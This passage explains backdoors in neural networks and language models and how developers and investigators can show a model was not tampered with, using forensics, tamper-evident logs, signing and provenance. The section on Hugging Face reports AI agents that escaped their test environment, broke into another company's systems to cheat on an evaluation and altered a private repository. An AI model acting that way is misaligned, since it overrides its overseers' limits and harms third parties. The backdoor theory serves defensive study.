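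| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse | For cosine networks, certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers; for ReLU networks, a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |
| What a successful detector would achieve | It would forge a digital signature | It would find a hidden pattern in apparently random numbers |

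In the black-box case, the backdoored model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Even someone with the model's full description would have to forge a signature to find such an input without the signing key, and signature schemes are designed to prevent forgery. That person might still notice the signature check in the model, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

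In the white-box attack, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. These numbers follow a hidden pattern but look random to anyone without the key. If a detector could recognise the resulting networks, anyone could test a batch of numbers for the pattern by training a network from them and running the detector on it. For cosine networks, this would amount to solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable and that underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem therefore depends on an unproven assumption, but it would be surprising if that assumption were false.

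The owner of a suspect model might hope to destroy a backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under further gradient descent. The paper calls this construction a proof of concept. An owner who trained such a network further would presumably notice that no weight had changed, which is suspicious. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training was an open question in 2022.

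### Catching the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is the trigger, as a monitor might do while a model is in use. The defender doesn't have to decide whether the model has a backdoor in general.

They describe this as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a second function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which, so random guessing wins half the time.

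The random trigger is essential. Suppose a function returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who could choose everything, including the trigger, could move the 1 to another input, and nobody could tell which function was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c · d · ε)

where c stands for a factor that stays within fixed bounds, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions available to the attacker are. It is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000, the defender will almost always catch a backdoor that changes one input in ten million, but may do no better than guessing against one that changes one input in a thousand.

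To win, the defender collects the suspect model's answers on a small random sample of inputs and fits a new function to them. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none of the changed inputs (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). The new function then usually predicts the answer that a model without the backdoor would give on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect model's answer.

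This takes impractically long in general, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Defence can be even easier than learning, for example with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long series. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can check a suspect input by counting the questions it passes through.

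Polynomial-size circuits can express practically any efficient computation, and there is provably no efficient defence for them if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, no efficient method can recognise the trigger in every kind of model, even when the defender has both the full model and the trigger.

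### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers (wrapping round at some maximum, as a clock does) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the user can repeat the procedure with new values of u and take the most common answer, without learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

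Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function (a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant). To get a safe answer for one input, the method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with that input, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two answers to the input. It repeats this and takes the median. The attacker can't have corrupted many of the random points without reducing the model's overall accuracy, which the user can measure. However, errors grow with the number of features, n. For the safe answer to be within δ of the right one, the model's own answers usually have to be within δ/(20n), which for 100 features is 2,000 times stricter.

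A defender can also rebuild a complete clean model when a limited number of strong patterns largely determine the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify these patterns, and any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same ones, whoever trained it. The defender then estimates the patterns' strengths from trustworthy data.

These methods assume nothing about the suspect model except that it is accurate, but they require the correct answers to have a simple, known structure. Nobody has shown that good answers to questions in English have a comparable structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues earlier proposed adding random noise to each input so that small changes to it no longer matter. This requires less structure, but an attacker who can make larger changes than the noise covers will defeat it.

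Like an election audit, removal makes the result safer but gives the developer no additional reason to say that nobody altered the original model.

### Extensions to deep networks and language models

Since 2022, researchers have tried to extend the white-box results to larger networks. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an earlier team did so for a class of neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, but such constructions "remain far from practical". The paper's own backdoors are statistically undetectable, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could not tell the backdoored models from honest ones, and breaking the cryptography would not expose them. This is consistent with the result of Christiano and colleagues for defenders with unlimited computing power, because those defenders receive a particular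 input to judge. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks.

An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot plant a rule for which inputs are triggers that is so obscure that a defender with full access to the model could never work it out. The proof applies if the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning which examples the attacker pairs with the bad response.

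He argues that if training on labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, that training procedure is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't have planted it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of trigger rule that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

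The defender in this theorem already has examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, and wants to reconstruct the rule behind them. Kaneko says his results don't cover detecting whether a model has a backdoor. They also exclude attackers who edit weights directly, manipulate the random numbers, or craft training inputs around a secret key, and an intruder on a training machine might do any of these.

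### Why the theorems favour evidence about the process

Inspecting a language model can still reveal tampering despite these theorems. The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer and a random first layer, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers, all trained by gradient descent. The obfuscation that would extend the proofs to language models is impractical. An intruder who spends a few hours on a company's server is much more likely to plant something crude, and the theorems don't rule out finding it by inspection.

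But the encouraging theorems are at least as far from practice. They require either a random trigger and an efficiently learnable class of functions, correct answers with a simple structure, or a supply of known triggers. None guarantees the developer of a model with 70 billion weights any minimum detection power. The developer still has to estimate a test's detection power by planting backdoors, and an attacker who knows the test can evade it, as Cohen's virus writer did by changing one digit pattern.

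The undetectability results share a more useful limitation, which is that they assume the detector sees only the finished model. An undetectable backdoored model looks like one that honest training could have produced, but it need not be identical to the one that honest training did produce. If an intruder swaps one for the other on a download server, comparing the file's hash with the original's exposes the swap, however well the backdoor is hidden. Without a reference copy, the owner can't treat a difference from another training run as evidence of tampering, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers also end with different weights.

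More information about training can help in the same way. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key from which the attacker built the altered function could easily find their otherwise undetectable trigger. They conjecture, without proof, that access to the entire training process, including the data, might make detection possible even when the finished model is obfuscated.

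Evidence about the training process has to cover how the random numbers were chosen. In the white-box attack, the trainer could prove that every training step was correct and still deliver a backdoored model. A second team that repeated the run from the recorded starting weights would reproduce the backdoor, so a matching result would not rule one out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. They add that proving a computation correct takes considerably more work than doing it, and that such proofs help little when the client relies on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers.

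A sound process does not rule out all tampering either. Poisoned data can pass through it unchanged, and a compiler like Thompson's can corrupt the software it relies on. But a developer can check the data separately, repeat steps on other machines and use a different compiler, so an attacker would have to corrupt several independent things in matching ways. Someone who has only a file of weights, by contrast, cannot rule out a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described, even if the model passes every test.

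## Investigations after a break-in

After a break-in, investigators can usually examine more than the finished file. The company's machines keep logs, its cloud providers keep records, and the intruder may have left tools behind. Investigators use this material to reconstruct what the intruder did, and say so if they find no unauthorised change. The strength of that finding depends mostly on which records someone chose to keep, often long before the break-in.

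### How investigators reach a negative finding

The developer with the 140-gigabyte weight file might discover on 20 March that an intruder has been in its network. Investigators would first set the period when the intruder could have had access. If the earliest trace they find is a login on 4 March from an unfamiliar address, the intrusion began on 4 March at the latest, but the intruder may have been there earlier without leaving a trace. A cautious team would therefore start the period at an earlier event, such as the day an administrator installed the vulnerable software. File dates are weak evidence of timing because an intruder can set a file's modification date to anything.

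Next, the team lists everything the intruder could have changed. They start with the accounts and machines they know the intruder controlled and add whatever those accounts could write to. They then add every password and key stored on those machines, and everything those give access to, and repeat this until the list stops growing. The list is deliberately too long, since most intruders touch only a small part of what they can reach. Permissions are the evidence that the intruder didn't change anything off the list. Microsoft had this kind of evidence in 2020, when it found that the intruders' account could only read code. To check each item on the list, the team needs either records or something to compare the item with.

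For each item, the team then checks whether a change would have left a record, who kept that record, how far back it goes and whether the intruder could have edited it. The records are often inadequate. Many servers record every login but not every write to a file, because recording every write produces an enormous number of entries.

It makes sense to search only after this. A quick method is to look for known signs of the intruder, such as the addresses they connected from or the hashes of their tools. A slower method is to list every write in the period and find the employee or scheduled job responsible for each one. This works even if the intruder made the important change from a new address with new tools. Finally, the team compares files with reference copies where these exist.

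For the developer, the result might look like this:

| What the intruder could write to | Records | Comparison | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file on the download server | Every write from 1 to 20 March, except for a gap from 6 to 8 March | Matches the February hash | The file there now is the original, but a swap that the intruder reversed by 8 March is possible |
| Training data | Every write since 10 January | No reference copy | No unexplained write since 10 January; no conclusion about earlier changes |
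| Checkpoints | Logins only | No reference copy | No conclusion |

The developer could truthfully summarise all three rows as "no evidence of tampering". A customer who read only that summary could not tell that the team had reached no conclusion about the checkpoints.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The start of the period matters because intruders often go unnoticed for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports yearly figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases, it was 122 days. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. They ran it in the memory of network devices such as routers, which have little storage and can't run the usual security tools, so investigators find few traces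 there.

Kutscher contrasts those 400 days with the common policy of deleting logs after 90 days. A rough calculation shows what this does to a search. Suppose investigators would notice 90% of the changes that fall within the period of their logs, and that the intruder was equally likely to make a change on any day. Then

detection power = 0.9 × (days of the intrusion that the logs cover) / (days the intrusion lasted)

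With 90 days of logs, the power is 90% for a 14-day intrusion, 66% for a 122-day one and 20% for a 400-day one. At 20%, as we saw earlier, finding nothing barely lowers the probability of tampering. These figures rest on the crude assumption that the intruder is equally likely to make the change on any day of the intrusion. The power would be higher against an intruder who explores for months before changing anything, and lower against one who makes the change at once and then only watches.

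An intruder who had been in the developer's systems for 122 days by 20 March would have entered on 18 November, when the model was still in training. An investigation limited to the download server in March would miss most of that intruder's opportunities to tamper.

Kaspersky, another security company, sells "compromise assessments", in which its analysts examine a whole network for signs of past or present intruders. According to Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps*, 30.8% of the incidents that its analysts found in 2025 had activity going back more than three months. The oldest had lasted almost four years. In May 2025 the analysts found malicious files from June and July 2021 on three domain controllers, the machines that manage a network's user accounts. The files belonged to a campaign that mines cryptocurrency, which suggests that even fairly crude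 malware can last for years if nobody looks for it. (The article also gives a figure of 52% for severe incidents, but describes it in one place as the share of severe incidents found after 90 days and in another as the share of late finds that were severe.)

An investigation can miss an intruder's footholds if it doesn't cover every machine the intruder could have reached, as happened in one of Kaspersky's cases. A response team had contained a serious intrusion at a midsize company, but had worked only within the scope of the original alert. It could honestly have reported that it had found no further sign of an intruder. The company then asked Kaspersky to check the rest of its network, and the analysts found several more footholds on machines that the first team had never examined. One of these was a scheduled job on a web server that downloaded a malicious program again whenever somebody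 deleted it.

Both sets of figures come from companies that sell investigations, and neither describes a random sample of organisations. Mandiant's clients had a problem serious enough that they hired Mandiant, and about 71% of Kaspersky's incidents were in its region for the Middle East, Turkey and Africa. More importantly, the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the real times are probably longer. Short log retention also distorts the figures, since investigators with 90 days of logs may date an older intrusion to the first entry they still have.

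### Logs that an intruder cannot quietly rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights can edit an ordinary log or replace the logging program with one that omits certain events. An ordinary log with no suspicious entries is therefore weak evidence that the system was not tampered with.

The simplest remedy is to send each log entry immediately to a second machine that has different administrators and accepts new entries but no changes. The intruder would then have to break into both machines to erase an entry. They could still stop the first machine from sending, but if it normally sends a message every minute, investigators can see when the messages stopped.

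A tamper-evident log takes a different approach. It doesn't prevent anyone from editing an entry, but it lets others detect the edit. In the basic design, called a hash chain, the logging program computes a running hash after each entry:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(i) is the running hash after that entry. Each running hash depends on every entry before it, so if someone deletes entry 500 from a log of 10,000 entries, the last running hash will be different.

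An intruder who controls the machine can delete a log entry and recompute the chain, and the new chain will be consistent. The chain therefore helps only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent running hash. Suppose the server sends its running hash to an outside firm every ten minutes, and an intruder gains administrator rights at 3.04 a.m. The firm already has the hash from 3.00, so the intruder can't alter any entry made before then without causing a mismatch. But they can rewrite the entries from the last four minutes, which may contain the only record of how they got in.

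Changing the key after each entry can close most of this gap. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code for each entry, then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. Since nobody can reverse the hash, an intruder who steals the current key can't forge codes for earlier entries. An auditor who kept the first key can derive all the others and check every code. The intruder could still cut off the end of the log, so the auditor also needs to know how many entries there should be.

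When many outsiders need to check a log, its operator can arrange the hashes in a tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. The operator can then prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying only about 20 other hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million. A similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. The outsiders must compare the final hash among themselves, or a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

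None of these designs ensures that log entries are true. Intruders who control a server also control what it records, and a tamper-evident log will preserve false entries along with true ones. It also omits any event that nobody configured the server to log. The log protects the history up to the takeover, but for anything later, investigators need records from machines that the intruders didn't control.

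### Two wordings at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In one sentence, it reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (apps that users run on its site), and called its container images and published packages "verified clean".

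The first wording means that a search found nothing, while the second suggests that somebody checked the objects themselves and found them intact. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) keeps this distinction in its summary, saying that the company was still investigating and had "yet to find evidence" of tampering with the public models.

A plausible reason for the difference is that Hugging Face makes its own images and packages, so it can compare each one with its build records or rebuild it, while the public models mostly belong to users, who upload new versions all the time. A hash can show that a model has changed since June, but not whether its owner wanted the change. An intruder with a user's stolen access token could upload a version that looks like the owner's work. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity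 on their accounts, which was sensible because an owner is the person most likely to recognise an upload they didn't make.

According to the post, the company ran AI models over a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days. Outside forensic specialists were also working on the investigation.

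But a fast analysis can still miss things, and the post doesn't report any test of how often this one does. A log of the attacker's actions also contains only actions that somebody has already attributed to the attacker. To support a claim about the public models, investigators would need to account for all writes to those models, including ones that looked like an ordinary user's. The post doesn't say whether they did this, which logs they used or how far back those logs went.

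It gives even less information about the stronger claim, so readers have to take that claim on trust. "Verified clean" could mean that staff compared every image with a hash recorded before the break-in, rebuilt the images from source, or ran a malware scanner over them. A scan would be much weaker evidence than the other two checks, because a scanner can miss a malicious line that is new to it.

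### What the later accounts changed

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It also published an animated replay of the same name, which counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from its own logs and from the agents' logs, which investigators recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The agents' logs are valuable because they could include actions that Hugging Face's systems failed to record. Even so, as SC Media points out, both companies' accounts are reconstructions from what the intrusion left behind in logging systems.

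The timeline gives representative commands but leaves out hostnames, live credentials and specific indicators of the attack. Publishing live credentials would have been dangerous, but because of the omissions, outsiders can follow what happened but can't repeat the search.

Two commentaries set out the timeline's findings on integrity. One is Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, from a company that sells access-control software. The other is by Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Together with the post of 16 July, they give this picture:

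| | 16 July | After the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Container images and packages | "Verified clean" | No unauthorised package shipped |
| Internal source repositories | Not mentioned | The agents had write access, but no change of theirs shipped |
| Internal databases | Not mentioned | The agents read one database but did not modify it |
| Customer content | Assessment still under way | The agents reached five datasets of benchmark solutions |

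Nothing in the right-hand column contradicts the statement of 16 July, but a reader of that statement could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the agents were never able to change Hugging Face's code. Dubach warns against this inference, pointing out that "no unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean that nobody had write access. He also considers the limited first notice appropriate, given what the company knew at the time.

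The finding about the database can similarly cover only the machines and the period for which investigators had records. The same limit applies to the finding that the network logs show no bulk extraction of data. As Dubach says, that finding doesn't prove that no data got out.

In August, OpenAI added in a technical report that the agents had changed a private Hugging Face repository, though nobody merged the change into the main code. It also reported that they had substituted a container image inside OpenAI's systems, though it found no evidence that any other workload had run it. An unauthorised change to a private repository is tampering, even if it never reaches users. Hugging Face's narrower claim has held up so far, but a claim that no tampering had occurred anywhere at the company would have been false.

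It is also much easier to show that a change didn't ship than to show that nobody made one. A change in a side branch reaches users only if somebody merges it, builds from it and publishes the result. Investigators can check the source revision behind each release, and there are usually few releases in a week. To show that nobody made any change, they would have to account for every write to every repository the agents could reach.

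The agents' apparent motive is a reason to assign a lower prior probability to a planted backdoor than after a break-in by spies. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the agent carried out the whole intrusion to cheat on the evaluation. Planting a backdoor in a popular model would not have helped it find test answers. Fortune (2026) also quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But the dry runs concern only requests to the cloud service, and the repository change shows that these agents were willing to alter other people's files.

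### A clean repository at SolarWinds

SolarWinds shipped a backdoor to customers in its product Orion, even though the source code was clean and the signature was valid. The company released the affected versions between March and June 2020 and later said that up to 18,000 customers might have installed them. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, when it investigated a break-in to its own systems and traced it to Orion.

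The attackers' implant on SolarWinds' build machine waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a doctored version, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual, so customers who relied on the signature were also relying on the build machine.

SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that the malicious code was not in its source repository. As far as anyone knows, that was true, but a clean repository is hardly any evidence that the finished product is clean. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from a server running SolarWinds' Orion software in May 2020, months before FireEye's discovery, and that SolarWinds engineers looked for a flaw in their code and found none. If they searched the source code for the cause, they had almost no chance of finding it, however carefully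 they read. Rebuilding the program on a separate machine and comparing the result with the shipped version could have exposed the tampering.

SolarWinds first dated the attackers' earliest access to September 2019, but later evidence led its chief executive to say in May 2021 that they might have been in the network as early as January 2019. The attackers had removed their implant from the build machines in June 2020, so anyone who inspected only the machines' current state in December 2020 could have declared them clean.

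### Microsoft's missing explanation

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China by investigators read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, which gave them access. The known harm was to confidentiality, but the case shows how a company can publish a wrong account of a break-in when the relevant logs are missing.

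The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It did so with the help of a log that tracks access to mailboxes, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. A victim without this log could have searched all its records and truthfully reported no evidence of a break-in. Even the State Department's alerts showed activity that might have been normal, and the rule that produced them had raised false alarms before. The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

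Microsoft had more difficulty determining how the hackers had obtained the key, which it had created in 2016. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key when it was made and an attacker with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It assigned a team to each. The teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

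On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published what it considered the most probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. In this account, a system that handled the key crashed in 2021, the key ended up in the saved copy of the system's memory, and the hackers later took that copy through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft, because it had not kept them for long enough, so the explanation was based on what could have happened.

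Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that its post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly about a correction. The corrected post said that Microsoft had not found a memory copy containing the key. When the board finished its report that month, the company still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

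If a company doesn't know when an intruder got in, it can't tell how far back to search, and if it doesn't know how, it can't be confident that it has identified everything else the intruder could have changed. The four-month delay was a separate, avoidable failure. A company that publishes a finding while its investigation continues should date it and correct it in the same place, since customers may still be relying on the old version.

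### OpenAI and the Axios package

Axios is a library that many programs use to exchange data over the web. In late March 2026, attackers took over a lead maintainer's account and published two malicious versions. These were available for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek, but one of them reached a process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. The process fetched a component by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, and it had no rule against using newly published packages.

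OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its software, and gives more of the basis for this finding than most such statements do. OpenAI hired an outside forensic firm, checked that its published apps had no unauthorised modifications, and reviewed every use of the affected certificate to notarise software. To notarise a finished app, a developer submits it to Apple, which scans it and issues an approval.

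The review of notarisations is good evidence because Apple takes part in each one. An intruder on OpenAI's build machine might erase the local logs, but would find it much harder to erase Apple's record of a submission. However, someone who stole the certificate could sign a malicious app without ever sending it to Apple, and the review wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI points out that a Mac would block such an app unless the user overrode the protection.

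OpenAI also had to decide whether the malicious code had stolen the certificate. It concluded that theft was unlikely, partly because of the order in which the process ran the code and loaded the certificate. It still treated the certificate as stolen, replaced it, and set 8 May as the date for revoking the old one. This was sensible because nobody could be certain that the certificate was safe, and making users update their apps does far less harm than leaving a stolen certificate in use.

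The page's question-and-answer section is worded less carefully. OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether its products or user data were compromised, then explains that it has found no evidence that they were. That lack of evidence supports high confidence that they were not compromised, but it does not justify an unqualified "No".

Nothing OpenAI has published since appears to overturn the April finding. Attackers later compromised packages from another project, TanStack, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) again reports that the company reviewed all notarisations and found no unauthorised modifications in its published software.

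The Axios statement doesn't specify what OpenAI compared its published apps with. For an app released before 31 March, when the malicious package ran, a hash recorded at release would have been enough. An app that the affected process signed that day would have had no earlier copy to match, so OpenAI would have needed another way to establish what the correct file was.

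## Comparison with a known good copy

If somebody recorded a file's hash before a break-in, investigators can hash the file again afterwards and compare the two. This takes minutes and needs almost no judgement. It works no matter how long the intruder stayed, which logs are missing or how cleverly the intruder hid the change. But the investigators must be sure that the intruder couldn't also have replaced the recorded hash. Signatures, public logs and provenance records help provide a reference they can trust.

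### Checking one file

To check whether a downloaded copy of the 140-gigabyte weight file is the one the developer released, a user computes its SHA-256 hash and compares it with the hash the developer published. If the file and the published hash came from the same server, a match shows little more than that the download arrived intact.

If the developer also signs the hash, with a private key kept on another machine, the user no longer has to trust the server. The user checks that the signature matches the hash of the download and that the public key is the developer's. An intruder on the server can replace the file, the hash and the signature, but can't make a new signature that matches the developer's public key. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), signing shows authenticity (the file came from the claimed publisher) as well as integrity.

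The user still has to get the public key from somewhere. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how to verify models from NGC, the company's model catalogue. Its sample commands fetch the model, the signature and the certificate containing the public key from the same service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate from an earlier download would notice the difference.

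### One signature for a whole model

A model release usually contains several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into pieces of about 20 gigabytes, so the developer might publish seven weight files and three small ones. Before the release, a signing program hashes all ten files and writes the hashes to a list called a manifest, which the developer signs once.

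Suppose that a single bit of the fourth weight file changes on the server. A user who hashes the download would see something like this (with invented hashes, cut to four characters):

| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 to weights-3 | 10 billion weights each | 3fa1, 70bc, d219 | The same |
| weights-4 | 10 billion weights | 9c07 | e25b |
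| weights-5 to weights-7 | 10 billion weights each | 18ee, a46d, 5b90 | The same |
| config.json | The number and size of the model's layers | 51de | The same |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into the pieces that the model processes | b8f3 | The same |
| Chat template | The wording and markers that the software puts around a user's message | 0ca7 | The same |

The mismatch doesn't show how much the change matters. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format for weights, flipping one bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10^36, while flipping another changes it by 0.6%. The check fails either way, and the manifest shows which file to download again.

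An attacker could edit the manifest to contain the new hash, but then the developer's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the edited manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the user's program has to already have the developer's public key and should reject signatures made with any other key.

Red Hat demonstrates the procedure on a small language model from IBM by signing the model's directory and then deleting config.json, which causes verification to fail. Separate signatures on each file would be weaker, because someone could combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that the developer never released.

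The leading format for such signatures is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. One OMS signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't require repackaging the model. The format has room for notes on details such as training data and hardware, but these were not yet supported in 2025. An OMS signature therefore shows which files the signer released, but by itself gives no evidence about how the signer trained the model.

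It also protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other auxiliary files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

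### Transparency logs

A company that signs with an ordinary key has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, a set of free signing services, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. The signing program logs in with a work account or as a particular automated job, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties this identity to the new key. The program signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log. The user only needs to know which identity to expect.

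Anyone who steals the login can also get a certificate, which is why the log matters. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that logging helps stop a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's name. The insider can still sign a model, but users' software can reject any signature that isn't in the log. The company can see any entry in the log, but someone there has to watch for entries the company didn't make.

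So that its operator can't quietly remove entries, the log uses the kind of hash tree we met earlier, called a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, with hashes h1 to h8, the operator computes the root, the single hash at the top, like this:

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h14 = H(h12, h34), h58 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h14, h58)

To prove that the log contains entry 3, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h58. The user hashes entry 3 to get h3, computes h34, h14 and the root in turn, and compares the result with the root the operator signed. To fake this proof, the operator would have to find different inputs with the same hash. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a log of a billion needs about 30.

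A proof of consistency shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the user last looked when there were six entries and the root was H(h14, h56). The operator now supplies h14, h56 and h78. The user checks that H(h14, h56) gives the old root and that H(h14, H(h56, h78)) gives the new one. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h14 would have changed, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

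These proofs don't stop an operator from showing one log to a customer and another to the developer, because each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions. The customer and the developer could detect this by comparing roots, but they may never be in contact.

Outside organisations called witnesses can make the comparison for them. A witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof of consistency between the two. An honest witness therefore never signs roots from two conflicting logs. The user's software accepts a root only if at least k of n known witnesses have signed it. To get both logs accepted, the operator needs 2k signatures in total. Each honest witness supplies at most one and each corrupt witness at most two, so

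corrupt witnesses needed ≥ 2k − n

If users require three signatures out of five, the operator needs only one corrupt witness to succeed. If users require four, the operator needs three corrupt witnesses. Requiring all five would be safer still, but then one witness going offline would stop everyone's checks.

A public log makes a second version of a model visible only if users or witnesses compare the log's roots. Even an honest log can hold signatures for two different models, and the developer learns of the one it didn't make only by reading the log. Google's announcement of the first stable version of a software library for signing models was therefore too strong in saying that public logging rules out split views, so that every user gets exactly the same model.

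### Records of how a file was made

A signature on a file identifies who released it but not how they made it. To learn how, a checker needs provenance, a signed record of the inputs and steps. In-toto is a framework for such records. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which of its outputs must become inputs to the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files.

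For the developer's model, the record of the data-cleaning step would contain the hash of the finished dataset, and the record of the training step would have to show the same hash for the dataset it read. If someone edited the dataset between the two steps, the hashes wouldn't match. In-toto can't detect a change made during a step by the machine that signs that step's record.

SLSA uses the in-toto format for its own provenance records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists their contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters and environment variables, and the hashes of dependencies. SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to forge this record:

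| Build level | Requirement | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The producer builds in a consistent way and supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | The ability to edit the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service runs the build, and creates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack on the service or on the way it handles the build |
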